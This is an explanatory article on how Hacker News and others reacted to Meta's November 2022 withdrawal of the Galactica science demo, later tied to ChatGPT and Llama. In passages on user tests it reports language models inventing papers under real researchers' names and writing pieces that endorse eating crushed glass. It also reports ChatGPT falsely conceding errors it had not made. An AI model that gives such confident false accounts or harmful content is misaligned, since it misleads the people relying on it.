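# How Hacker News reacted to Meta's withdrawal of Galactica in November 2022

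## What Galactica was, why Meta withdrew it, and where Hacker News discussed it

Galactica was a language model for science, a program trained mostly on research papers to predict what text comes next. Meta, which owns Facebook, released it on 15 November 2022 as a public web demo that wrote encyclopedia articles, literature reviews and lecture notes on request. Users soon found that much of its output was false. The model stated errors in the even tone of a textbook and cited papers that did not exist, a failing that researchers call hallucination. Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

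Some of the people who tried the demo argued about it on Hacker News, a site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Its users, many of them programmers, submit links, vote on them and comment.

### A model trained on papers

Galactica was built by Papers with Code, a team within Meta's research arm, Meta AI, that also ran a website matching machine-learning papers with their code. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied the launch, starts from the problem of information overload. In May 2022 researchers were submitting an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone, and search engines could only point readers to documents. The team wanted a single neural network that would absorb the literature and write surveys of it. They expected this to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

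The training text came to 106 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 48 million papers supplied 83 percent of it. The rest was mainly computer code, reference works, and databases of molecules and proteins, with about 1 percent from filtered web pages. The collection was small for the time; OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had each been trained on at least 300 billion tokens. The team hoped that carefully chosen text would make up for the smaller quantity, and trained on the collection a little over four times. They used only open-access material, so a good deal of the scientific literature was missing.

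Galactica came in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are a model's trained numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's help. Taylor and colleagues kept the largest version small enough to run on a single server so that outside researchers could use it.

### How it wrote text and references

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* (JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues, 2022), an article for the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, illustrates the consequence with a sentence that begins to explain why Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada. A model given that opening will go on to explain the invasion without looking up whether it happened.

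Galactica was also close to a base model, one trained only to continue text, without later training to follow instructions (instruction tuning) or decline requests. The team mixed about 358 million tokens of sample tasks, such as questions with answers and texts with summaries, into the training material so the model could handle common requests. They left instruction tuning for future work.

Galactica generated references the same way it generated other text. Before training, the team rewrote each citation in the training papers as an opening marker, the cited paper's title, an author's surname and a closing marker. For example, where a paper mentioned long short-term memory, an older type of neural network, the training text contained "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between two markers. The model learned from millions of such passages which titles tend to follow which sentences. When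 writing an article, it could then generate a reference in this format, token by token, wherever a scientist would cite something. A user could also force a citation by typing the opening marker at the end of a sentence. No step checked the generated titles against a list of existing papers.

Taylor and colleagues had considered giving every paper an alphanumeric code and training the model to predict that code instead of the paper's title. They chose titles because they gave more accurate citations, but noted that titles were also more prone to hallucination, at least in the smaller models, because a title is ordinary text.

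They then measured how often the model named the right paper. In two tests, one on machine learning and one on other fields, the model had to name the paper that introduced a given concept. In the third, they gave it a passage from a real paper, cut off just before a citation, and it had to supply the reference. For comparison, they ran the same tests on retrieval systems, which search an index of existing papers.

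| Test | Number of items | Galactica, largest model | Best retrieval system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning concepts | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Citations in real passages | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Taylor and colleagues presented these figures as a success, and Galactica did do better than the retrieval systems. But on the third test, which is the closest to what the demo did when it wrote a survey, the largest model was wrong almost two times in three. A wrong answer could be a real paper that was the wrong one to cite or a paper that did not exist, and the scores do not separate the two. Retrieval systems are wrong more often, but their wrong answers are at least papers that a reader can find.

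Galactica's other headline results were strong for 2022, though later models have long since surpassed them. The largest Galactica model gave the right formula for 68.2 percent of 434 well-known equations when asked for them by name, compared with 49.0 percent for the latest GPT-3 at the time. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 41.3 percent, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 35.7 percent. On MATH, a set of harder problems, it scored 20.4 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for PaLM, a model more than four times its size. However, Chinchilla did better in most high-school subjects, and Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, scored 33.6 percent on MATH.

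The largest Galactica model scored 26 percent on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that measures whether a model's answers are true. That beat the 21 percent of OPT, Meta's earlier general-purpose model, but Taylor and colleagues still called the score low and inferred that poor training data could not be the whole explanation. They listed a verification layer, to give assurance that a model's output was correct, as future work and called it critical for any production use, but the demo opened without one.

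### Forty-seven hours online

Meta launched Galactica on a Tuesday. According to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022), Meta's website advertised a new way to "access and manipulate what we know about the universe" and suggested asking for literature reviews, wiki articles, lecture notes and answers to questions. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* lists other advertised uses: solving maths problems, writing scientific code, and annotating molecules and proteins.

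Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, later said that the demo had four disclaimers about hallucination, in remarks that the programmer Willison (2023) republished on his blog. JPxG and colleagues were less impressed, writing that the site's note on its limits came at the bottom of a long explanation of how good it was. Both descriptions can be true, since a visitor who read everything would have known that the output might be false, but the text box's position at the centre of the page encouraged people to type before reading.

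The demo's answers could be entirely wrong. Zulip Chat Archive's *Galactica* (2022) preserves a conversation among users of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, who tried the demo on 17 November. One of them, Johan Commelin, asked for an article on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to verify a difficult modern theorem in Lean. Galactica returned an entry on a video game of that name, released for the Xbox 360 in July 2007 and played with the Kinect motion sensor, which Microsoft did not begin to sell until 2010. Commelin could see the error at once, but an invented entry on a subject the reader did not know would have been much harder to catch. Vice reported that some of the demo's made-up papers carried the names of real scientists. It also noted that queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automatic filters.

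That Thursday, Papers with Code announced on Twitter that it had "paused the demo for now". It thanked people for trying the demo and for their feedback, and said the models were still available to researchers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, linked to the announcement and wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" His post influenced the tone of the quarrel that followed more than the announcement did.

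Reports disagree about how long the Galactica demo was up. *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* has Meta withdrawing it two days after its release, while Computing, JPxG and colleagues, and a widely shared *MIT Technology Review* headline put the figure at three. Twitter post IDs encode the time of posting, and they place the pause notice at around 15:05 UTC on 17 November, about 47 hours after the launch announcement. LeCun's comment followed a little over two hours later. The counts differ because the demo was up for about 48 hours, but those hours fell on three calendar days.

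Meta's fullest public explanation at the time was the word "feedback". Reporters attributed the withdrawal to the criticism, and LeCun's post strongly suggests the same. Taylor's later account supports this. He said the team had been overstretched, had released a demo of a base model "without checks", and had lost sight of criticisms they knew were possible. They had also hoped to learn what scientists would ask such a model, because real requests would help train the next one. He said journalists then asked it questions outside its field, but he conceded that the team "should have known better".

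Meta withdrew only the web demo. The Decoder (2022) confirmed on 18 November that the demo was staying offline while the models remained available. The notice described them as "available for researchers", but anyone could download them without Meta's approval. The code page from Papers with Code listed all five models and a one-line command for installing the software, and Snoswell and Burgess, writing for Australia's ADM+S Centre on 29 November, still described the code as available for anyone to use. The weights are still on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where the model card, Meta AI's *galactica 120b*, specifies a non-commercial licence and includes a warning about hallucination. Anyone with the hardware could therefore still produce the same false articles after 17 November, but casual visitors could no longer do so through a browser.

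### Hacker News and its threads

A Hacker News thread is one submitted link or question and all the comments under it. Replies are indented beneath the comment they answer, so a long thread branches into many separate arguments. Users upvote submissions, and the votes appear beside the title as points.

A story's place on the front page depends on those points and on its age. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic formula divides a story's points by a power of the time since submission. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), an outside analysis, calls that exponent gravity. With any exponent above 1, a story twice as old as its neighbour needs more than twice the points to hold the same place, so even popular threads sink within a day or so. Rank also depends on user flags, software that demotes overheated discussions, weights attached to particular accounts or sites, and moderators'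 decisions. A quarrel about a famous scientist's temper is the sort of discussion that could trigger the demotion software.

Comments follow the same ranking rules, but their scores are not public, which matters for anyone trying to say what Hacker News thought. The site hid them in 2011, and in May of that year *Want Hacker News Comment Scores Back* (HNPoints, 2011) advertised a service meant to restore them. The thread under that advertisement shows 234 points for the submission and a count of 150 comments, but no score beside any single comment. Users can see the scores of their own comments, and downvoted comments turn grey.

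Comment rankings and story points on Hacker News can't show what most users thought of Galactica. A reader of an old thread can see that a comment ranked near the top, but not whether five people or two hundred voted for it. Story points don't measure agreement either, because users can't downvote stories. Those who think an article is unfair can only flag it or leave it alone, and some may well upvote a link to see it disputed.

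The only trace of the launch discussion preserved in the press is in Al-Sibai's Futurism report, *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*. Al-Sibai drew on a post by David Chapman that linked to a Y Combinator thread containing the demo's best-known fabrication, an article on bears in space.

Two further threads dealt with the withdrawal. At 14:03 UTC on 19 November, the user ystad submitted the *MIT Technology Review* article "Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online". At 14:49 UTC on 23 November, the user Tomte submitted a post about LeCun from a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022). The Hacker News title left out the word "Bigshot".

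By then the demo had been offline for days, so anyone in either thread who hadn't tried it had to download the model or rely on what others reported. Both threads also started from the same critical account of what Meta had done, because one linked to the *MIT Technology Review* article and the other to a blog post that opens with a long quotation from it.

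## The dispute over invented facts: the critics and LeCun's defenders

The best-known example used against Galactica came from Hacker News. While the demo was open, a commenter there used it to write a Wikipedia-style article on "bears in space". Critics and reporters soon shared the article as proof of the model's flaws.

### Bears in space

No bear has flown in space, so the request had a false premise. A human encyclopedist would have pointed this out or written about cartoon bears instead. Galactica could only continue text, and it wrote a history of bears in space. According to Al-Sibai, the article described a Soviet bear named Bars that flew aboard Sputnik 2. Sputnik 2 was a real spacecraft, but it carried the dog Laika, who died on the flight in November 1957. JPxG and colleagues mention the spacefaring bears as an example of claims that the model supported with fake citations.

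A search engine given the same words might have found nothing relevant, which would have been informative. Galactica had no equivalent of an empty results page, except on a few filtered topics. The bear article showed this more clearly than a wrong date would have. It was weaker evidence about how the model would serve working scientists, who would have no reason to request such an article, and LeCun's side later emphasized that difference.

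The article reached the press through David Chapman, a writer on AI, who linked to the Hacker News thread and commented, "It's hilariously bad." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, saw Chapman's post the same evening. He sent readers to it in *A Few Words About Bullshit* and credited Chapman as perhaps the first to point out the fabrications. *MIT Technology Review* then used the bears as its example of a fiction that anyone could spot. From there, the example returned to Hacker News through the links that opened the two threads on the withdrawal.

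Al-Sibai's report does not name the user who generated the article or include any of the replies. It therefore shows what one person got out of the demo, but not how others in the thread reacted to the bear.

People on other sites played with the demo in much the same way. On MetaFilter, a community discussion site, the thread *Next Into the AI Woodchipper* (2022) opened on the day of the launch with papers on ion cannons and on deflector shields versus proton torpedoes. It also included a pilot study that used hamsters to test lasers for destroying bridges. Later, *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, on the technology news site Slashdot, drew 57 comments on the same *MIT Technology Review* article that Hacker News users were discussing.

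### Tests by people who knew the answers

Specialists who asked Galactica about their own subjects got more damaging results. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried two ordinary requests on launch day. In *Experiment with GALACTICA* (2022), he printed both outputs and sorted their contents into right and wrong.

He first asked for a wiki article on the experiment to determine the gravitational constant. Galactica instead described Gravity Probe B, a NASA satellite that tested two predictions of general relativity. It correctly named Leonard Schiff as the physicist who proposed the experiment and Francis Everitt as its leader. But it described Schiff as a graduate student at Princeton in 1960, when he had held a doctorate from MIT since 1937, and it dated Everitt's doctorate to 1967, eight years late. In its account, NASA also cancelled the earlier Gravity Probe A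 in 1966 for lack of money, although that probe flew in 1976.

The second request was for an article on the transit of Venus, when the planet passes directly between the Earth and the Sun. Galactica defined the event correctly but credited the first recorded transit to the Greek astronomer Aristarchus in 362 BC, about half a century before he was born and some two thousand years before the telescope was invented. It then gave a long list of dates, including eighteen in the seventeenth century. As Davis pointed out, a century has at most two transits, eight years apart. The list included the two real ones, in 1631 and 1639, but a reader had no way to pick them out.

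Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, also asked about things he knew. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reports that he requested information on building realistic 3D avatars of clothed people from a single image or video. Galactica returned a nonexistent paper and code repository, which it credited to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. In another case it produced the abstract of an invented paper attributed to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. Black concluded that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".

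According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Marcus tested Galactica and found that 85 percent of the information in its article about him was incorrect, though plausibly phrased. The Decoder doesn't explain how he divided the article into separate claims, which affects the percentage, so the figure is best taken as a rough sign that most of the article was wrong.

These tests supported a broader argument that readers new to a subject would struggle to tell Galactica's facts from its inventions. Readers usually judge an unfamiliar text partly by its style, and Galactica had learned the style of scientific writing from millions of papers. It described Schiff's real proposal and his imaginary years as a student in the same even tone. Someone who already knew Schiff's career could separate the two but had little need of the article. Everyone else would have to check every sentence,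 losing much of the time the model was supposed to save. Ars Technica made a similar observation about wrong dates and animal names that only a reader with deep knowledge would catch.

Some of the errors Davis collected, however, were visible to any attentive reader. One article warned against confusing "GP-B" with Gravity Probe B, which are the same thing. The other gave 1882 as the date of the last known transit but included a picture caption about the transit of 2004. A layperson could tell from such contradictions that an article might be unreliable, but not which of its other statements were false. An invented paper under a real researcher's name might contain no contradiction.

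### LeCun's case for a writing aid

LeCun pictured Galactica's user as a scientist writing about a familiar subject, while the critics pictured someone reading about an unfamiliar one. The Decoder reports that he compared Galactica to a driving assistant in a car, a convenience that did not replace scientific work or thinking. In an exchange with Davis, he described a tool that would fill in text, suggest references and build tables of results, while the author supplied the substance of the paper.

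LeCun gave a fuller version of his defence in the comments on a blog post by Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University. The post, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*, had attacked LeCun's response to the critics. Tomte submitted it to Hacker News, so users who followed the link could read LeCun's defence there too. The page does not identify the commenters who argued with him as Hacker News users.

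LeCun wrote that Galactica was best viewed as a "super predictive keyboard". It guessed what an author was likely to type next, including references and formulas. On that description, a wrong guess does little harm. Someone writing a paper on Gravity Probe B knows when Schiff took his doctorate and deletes the error, just as a person typing on a phone ignores a bad suggestion. The critics' main premise, that the reader can't tell true from false, wouldn't apply.

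This is a good answer for prose on a subject the author has mastered. It works less well for references, because a scientist who asks for one is often looking for a paper they haven't read. They can search for the title to check that it exists, but they have to remember to do it. The driving comparison has a similar weakness, because an author can't see that a well-formed citation is wrong the way a driver can see the car drifting.

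Other commenters on the blog made arguments that LeCun had not. One, signing as Jack, objected to a description of language models as generators of random nonsense. He argued that such a generator would not do well on multiple-choice questions or mathematical problems, and that the Galactica paper had shown good results on both. He complained that nobody was engaging with those results. David, the commenter he was answering, replied that what mattered was how the program performed when other people used it, and that it produced some true statements and some false ones without distinguishing between them. Both descriptions of the model were accurate. Scoring above its rivals is evidence that the model has learned something, but a user can't tell from the score whether a particular answer is true.

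Another commenter, Isaiah, valued the demo as a place to experiment. He imagined scientists using Galactica to question a paper, asking the reason for an assertion or what would happen with a different example. Developers had built many useful functions on top of GPT-3, and he expected them to do the same with Galactica by trying different requests. He thought removing the web page would slow them down, and he called Marcus's talk of danger "paternalistic nonsense".

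### The warnings and the advertising

Defenders could fairly reply that Meta had been open about the problem. AI Business reported that every output carried the warning "Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." When the journalist Tristan Greene accused the model of producing hateful material, LeCun told him to read the paper's section on toxicity and bias. A Meta spokesperson called Galactica a research experiment and "not a source of truth" in remarks to CNET that Gizmodo repeated. One commenter on Gelman's blog, who was undecided about language models, wrote that none of the critical tweets they had seen showed anything the developers hadn't already said.

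Meta's launch, however, had advertised whole articles on request. LeCun himself had told people to type in some text, and that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Gelman quoted that sentence back to LeCun and said it had given him the impression that the program wrote the whole paper. On her blog AI Weirdness, the researcher Janelle Shane blamed Meta for promoting Galactica as a model that worked, rather than for its flaws, which other large language models shared.

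The critics had the stronger argument. A predictive keyboard suggests the next few words to someone who is already writing, but the demo took a title and returned an article. The warning under the article was true and easy to see, but it applied equally to every sentence, so readers couldn't use it to tell which ones to distrust. LeCun had also specifically promised "relevant references", and Black found invented ones.

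### Absurd requests and ordinary ones

LeCun's other main complaint was that people had misused the demo. Greene, for example, described in The Next Web (2022) getting Galactica to write about the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass. The glass paper recommended eating it as a source of "dietary silicon". LeCun wrote on Gelman's blog that condemning the model over such requests was a bit like banning kitchen knives because someone could stab people with them. He added that most of the critiques came from people who had read the negative tweets but never tried Galactica.

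Gelman asked what it could mean to "abuse" a model. LeCun himself had said that Meta put up the demo so that people could try it, find weaknesses and give feedback. Gelman thought typing in "eating crushed glass" was a legitimate way to do all three, especially since other people might want to mass-produce antisemitic articles in earnest. He shared LeCun's annoyance at people who joined in the criticism without having used the program, but was also annoyed at those who praised it without having used it.

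LeCun was right that the glass paper revealed little about Galactica's value to a chemist. JPxG and colleagues observed that if eating glass were healthy, papers about it would probably look like the one the model wrote. The glass and bear examples showed that the model would write from false premises, but not how often it failed when the premises were true.

But the charge of misuse doesn't apply to the ordinary requests. Davis had asked about a gravity experiment and a planetary transit, and Black about his own field. JPxG and colleagues asked for an article on their newspaper and got fluent prose that described it as having started in print, when it has always been online. LeCun asked Davis whether manufacturers should put spikes on the shafts to stop people from using screwdrivers as hammers. Davis said no, but added that they shouldn't advertise screwdrivers for hammering nails. The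 demo's home page had specifically suggested typing in a title to get a wiki article, and he had done so.

Galactica handled some ordinary requests well. A commenter on Gelman's blog asked the live demo for an article on word embeddings, a standard way of representing words as lists of numbers, and posted the unedited result. It is a sound introduction. Greene's statement that everything Galactica produced was "demonstrably wrong" is therefore too strong, as the correct parts of Davis's outputs also show. Word embeddings are a favourite topic of machine-learning papers, which may have helped. Nobody in the dispute tested a fair sample of everyday requests and counted the failures. People posted the examples they thought worth sharing, and they had little reason to post a dull, correct article.

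### Possible harm and demonstrated harm

The two sides were furthest apart on consequences. The Decoder quotes Marcus as predicting a "tipping point in a gigantic increase in the flow of misinformation" unless someone stopped the model. Black described how a scientist using Galactica might leave an invented reference in a submission and reviewers might miss it. Other authors would then copy the reference from the published paper, until Pumarola and Alldieck had citations for work they never did. Greene worried about deliberate deception. He argued that people who spread false claims don't announce that a machine wrote them, and that a button that produces scientific-looking text would let them work faster than any journalist could correct them.

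LeCun thought that these forecasts greatly overestimated the risk and didn't weigh the benefits fairly. He told Greene that avoiding being fooled was the literal job of academics and journalists, and accused him of assuming that they were incompetent at it. On Gelman's blog, he compared the critics to earlier opponents who had been frightened by new technology, going back to the Catholic Church's fear of the printing press. Another commenter there objected that the makers of a tool share responsibility for what people do with it, even if it is hard to foresee how much good and harm will result.

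Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and teacher, supported the researchers in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, a letter to readers of his newsletter. He framed the issue as a balance of benefit and harm, and repeated LeCun's point that the predicted misuse had largely not occurred. The Decoder cited GPT-3 as a precedent. People had feared a glut of fake news when OpenAI introduced it, but by November 2022 that did not seem to have happened, even though similarly powerful models had become freely available.

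That record counted against the most dramatic predictions, but it was weak support for the demo. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in stages and used many methods to limit misuse, as The Decoder itself noted, while anyone could use Galactica from its first day. The demo's two days online were also too short to test Black's prediction, since a paper usually takes months to pass through review and longer to gather citations. The critics had shown that the model could produce convincing false papers, but not that any of these had fooled anyone.

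Gelman said he had no idea whether the good would outweigh the bad, and he wanted Meta to put the demo back up so that more people could play with it. He disagreed with LeCun about who was responsible for its removal. LeCun had approvingly shared a message telling Marcus that critics like him had got a useful demo removed and were "why we can't have nice things". Gelman replied that Meta had made that decision and that outsiders had no obligation to keep quiet. LeCun then explained that the Papers with Code team, distraught at the reaction, had taken the demo down without instruction from management or the press office. He said he had spoken up because some critics had accused his colleagues of ill intent or unethical behaviour. Gelman thanked him for the clarification but wrote that if the team had made the choice, it still didn't seem fair to blame the critics.

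## What the episode meant for views on releasing models to the public

Developers have four main options for how much access to give outsiders. Meta took down the Galactica demo, which was the easier way to use the model, but left the weights online, a release it could no longer reverse.

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open demo | Output, through a web page | Filters, updates and whether the page stays up | Galactica's demo, ChatGPT |
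| Downloadable weights | The model itself | The licence, but not the copies | Galactica's weights, Llama 2 |
| Gated release | The model, once the developer approves them | Who gets it, unless someone leaks a copy | The first Llama |
| No release | Nothing, or a research paper | Everything | Google's unreleased rival to ChatGPT in December 2022 |

An open demo lets many people look for faults, and the developer can act on what they find. Downloadable weights also let outside researchers study and modify the model without asking permission, but nobody can recall them. In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter to Meta about Llama, the family of language models that followed Galactica, senators argued that developers can adapt centralized models in response to abuse, while open ones stay available to criminals permanently.

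A gated release, which gives a model only to approved users, is a compromise. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter, supporters of limited access think institutions are best placed to study models and learn to control them, while supporters of open access expect free enquiry to bring more innovation and social benefit. Withholding a model altogether also protects the developer's reputation. Google would not launch a ChatGPT rival because of "reputational risk", according to a Verge headline from 14 December 2022 listed in Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*.

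### The same argument six months earlier

Hacker News users were already arguing about access to models in May 2022, when Meta released OPT, its general-purpose language model. Meta gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it, but it published the training logbook, a record of crashes and repairs. Several commenters praised Meta for showing how messy the work had been.

One user, mgraczyk, was dismayed that people found the "luddite argument" against such models persuasive. mgraczyk said the critics didn't want anyone to poke at or study a technology that might be dangerous, and that they never made testable predictions. Another user, trention, replied by predicting that language models would increase the amount of fake news online at least tenfold before the end of the decade, and that within ten years everyone would see the models' overall influence on society as negative.

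The user notahacker replied that fake news was already cheap to write and that people were better than machines at tailoring it to an audience, so text generators would mostly produce spam blogs. Viliam1234 answered that if writing became a hundred times cheaper, propagandists could post everything and let social networks select what spread best. The user nomel thought a flood of fakes would make readers more careful, but AlexCoventry doubted it because people had gone on believing claims of a stolen election from discredited sources.

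LeCun and his critics repeated much of this in November, but Hacker News users had already held these views before Galactica.

### ChatGPT's first week on Hacker News

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta withdrew the Galactica demo. ChatGPT also invented facts and references, but it stayed online and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat (2023).

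In the first days after ChatGPT's launch, Hacker News users discussed an article whose author had used it to plan a start-up. One commenter recalled that invented sources had been "the biggest and loudest concern with Meta's Galactica". The commenter had asked ChatGPT how many people spoke French in France before the Revolution, and told it to cite sources. It answered 28.5 percent in one session and 36 million people in another, although the country had fewer than 30 million inhabitants. When the commenter objected, ChatGPT apologized and repeated the figure.

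The same person asked ChatGPT for a history of the year 2020 for the Portland Thorns, an American women's soccer team. It described a first-place finish in a regular season that the pandemic had cancelled, and cited web pages that did not exist.

Other commenters made similar complaints without mentioning Galactica. One called ChatGPT "a plausible idiot" whose mistakes were obvious only to people who knew the subject. Another had asked his wife, a physician, to try medical questions. The answers looked fine to him, but she found almost all of them subtly and dangerously wrong. This had been the critics' main argument against Galactica two weeks earlier.

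Commenters in the thread also described many things they had found ChatGPT good for. The co-founder of a jigsaw puzzle company had taken about half of the text on its website from ChatGPT. A programmer had pasted in some code, asked for a new feature and got a nearly working version after a few corrections. Someone else wrote that AI is useful "to the degree that being wrong is okay", since a person can read ten poems and keep the good one, but a self-driving car has to be right the first time.

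### Why ChatGPT had a warmer reception

That remark suggests the best explanation for the difference. Meta had advertised Galactica for literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, where errors matter and are hard to see. People used ChatGPT for whatever they liked, and they could judge the results of many of these tasks, since a programmer can run the code and a shop owner can reject a bad slogan. They also had more time to discover such tasks because OpenAI kept ChatGPT online.

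ChatGPT also benefited from the training added to its base model. Slashdot's *What is ChatGPT, the AI Chatbot That's Taking The Internet By Storm* quotes OpenAI's announcement that the chatbot could "admit its mistakes, challenge incorrect premises, and reject inappropriate requests". Galactica, which was close to a base model, had no comparable training, and its most widely shared failures came from false premises and offensive requests. A MetaFilter discussion, *My goal is to be helpful, harmless, and honest*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT's base model had been available to developers for about ten months. The base model had caused no comparable excitement, which suggests that much of the excitement about ChatGPT came from the added training, the chat format and the free web page.

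The training was far from complete, however. Hacker News users tried to get ChatGPT to write an advertisement claiming that a blue baseball cap would help its wearer "get laid". One posted a full script for a commercial, and another posted a refusal on ethical grounds. A third commenter thought that ChatGPT was no better informed than GPT-3 and that its vaguer language only made its errors harder to find. If so, the training improved the model's reception more than its accuracy.

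Meta and OpenAI both warned about hallucination, so their launch claims differed less than people sometimes suggest. But OpenAI put the warning in its ChatGPT announcement and called the problem "challenging" to fix, as VentureBeat noted, while Meta's warning accompanied a promise of finished articles. Hacker News users disagreed about whether ChatGPT had been oversold. One blamed marketers for making such tools sound superhuman, while another asked who had done that and thought the companies themselves had been restrained.

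The effect of the developer's reputation is harder to assess. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, a critique of the demo, called OpenAI more conscientious about ethics, "though still imperfect", and noted that Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team earlier in 2022. That may have made some people quicker to condemn Meta. On Hacker News, though, the early praise for ChatGPT was mostly about what commenters had got it to do, and commenters there had praised Meta for OPT only months before.

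### Three accounts from Meta

A year after the launch, two of the people involved explained what they thought had gone wrong. In the remarks that Willison republished, Ross Taylor said the demo went out unchecked because the team had too much work. He said the team had only eight people, about a tenth the size of other language-model teams at the time, and had assumed that people would accept the model "warts and all" in a spirit of openness.

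Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, put more weight on public expectations. She told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release, but people had suddenly treated it as a product. She said Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations, and she regretted that Meta had released the model without a guide to responsible use.

LeCun has laid the blame outside Meta. In his later account, hostility drove a team of five to withdraw the demo.

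The numbers don't match, and the paper by Taylor and colleagues lists nine authors. The three may have been counting different people, such as everyone who worked on the model or only those who ran the demo. The disagreement about why the demo came down matters more. Pineau said that Meta removed it "to make sure that people were not misled into using it", which makes the withdrawal a safety measure. LeCun had told Gelman's readers in 2022 that the team acted on its own because the reaction had upset them. Both motives could have been present, but Pineau's account implies that Meta should have prepared the release better, and LeCun's implies that the critics should have behaved better.

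Pineau and LeCun also contradict each other about what Galactica was for. She said using it "to actually write your papers" had never been the intent. The same VentureBeat article quotes LeCun describing it as "designed to help scientists write scientific papers". His description fits the launch advertising, so the public is unlikely to have invented the expectation Pineau complained about. Taylor's account is the most convincing of the three because he admits his own team's mistake and because it explains how people who knew about the flaws could still release the demo in that form.

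### Llama's gate and the leak

Galactica visibly affected how Meta released its next major language model. When Meta released Llama in February 2023, it offered no public demo, and researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society.

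His answer is direct evidence that the episode influenced the decision, but it leaves out that Meta was already cautious about releases. Meta had restricted the largest OPT model months before anyone complained about Galactica. Fast Company Middle East reports that LeCun had often seen the company resist releasing its AI research for fear of legal trouble and public backlash. Galactica's unrestricted launch was therefore closer to an exception, and Meta returned to its earlier caution with Llama.

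Access to Llama's weights stayed restricted for about a week before someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Hacker News users soon shared their results. One of them, MacsHeadroom, ran the largest version on a single rented graphics processor for $1.50 an hour and judged its output at least as good as that of davinci, a GPT-3 model. The same user added that comparing it with ChatGPT was a mistake. Analytics India Magazine reported that another Hacker News user, WithinReason, had asked the leaked model about the meaning of life. The magazine noted that Llama was a plain language model, whereas ChatGPT was a chatbot built on a tuned one.

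People had judged Galactica more harshly than Llama for the same lack of tuning. The form of release probably explains some of the difference. Anyone could use the Galactica demo by typing into a text box, whereas trying Llama meant finding the files, renting or owning suitable hardware, and adjusting settings. People willing to do that were likely to know what a base model was.

Access to language models soon became much easier. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison described running Llama on his laptop in March 2023, years before he had expected to run a model of that class on his own hardware. He was excited, but he also listed spam, romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalization among the likely harms. Requiring Meta's approval did not always prevent misuse either. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT that users had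 prompted to produce hate speech. The chatbot's developer said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, and LeCun acknowledged that giving the technology away carried a risk of abuse. Meta's policy of caution, which he had attributed to Galactica, had lasted about five months, although in practice the caution had lasted only a week.

### Whether waiting would have helped

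One argument for holding a model back is that its developers can fix the hallucinations first, but Hacker News users have disagreed about whether that is possible. In April 2024 they discussed *Oh My*, a blog post by the software developer Tim Bray about a chatbot's false statements on a subject he knew well. One commenter, djoldman, argued that language models "ONLY produce hallucinations", because they are trained to produce likely text and some of it happens to be true. Another, timr, objected that the word "hallucination" makes a basic property of the technology sound like a bug.

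The user sungho_ considered this defeatist, arguing that developers were constantly reducing hallucinations and that anyone could see an improvement by asking a model to double-check its answer. That test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Hacker News commenter had pointed out during ChatGPT's first week that the chatbot would readily say it had made a mistake when it hadn't. Still, sungho_ was right that an error rate can fall without reaching zero. A third user, jillesvangurp, worked at a company that paid for ChatGPT and found it very useful, but did not blindly trust it. LeCun had wanted scientists to treat Galactica in much the same way.

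LeCun thinks that language models will never overcome hallucination. In a March 2025 post, *Any insider takes on Yann LeCun's push against current architectures?*, vessenes asked Hacker News to assess LeCun's reasoning. It starts from the way these models choose one token at a time. In a simple version of the argument, each token has the same independent chance *e* of sending the answer off course, and the answer cannot recover. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 percent, an answer of 200 tokens has about a 13 percent chance of being right throughout. LeCun proposes instead to score a whole response at once and train the system to minimize that score, which he calls its energy.

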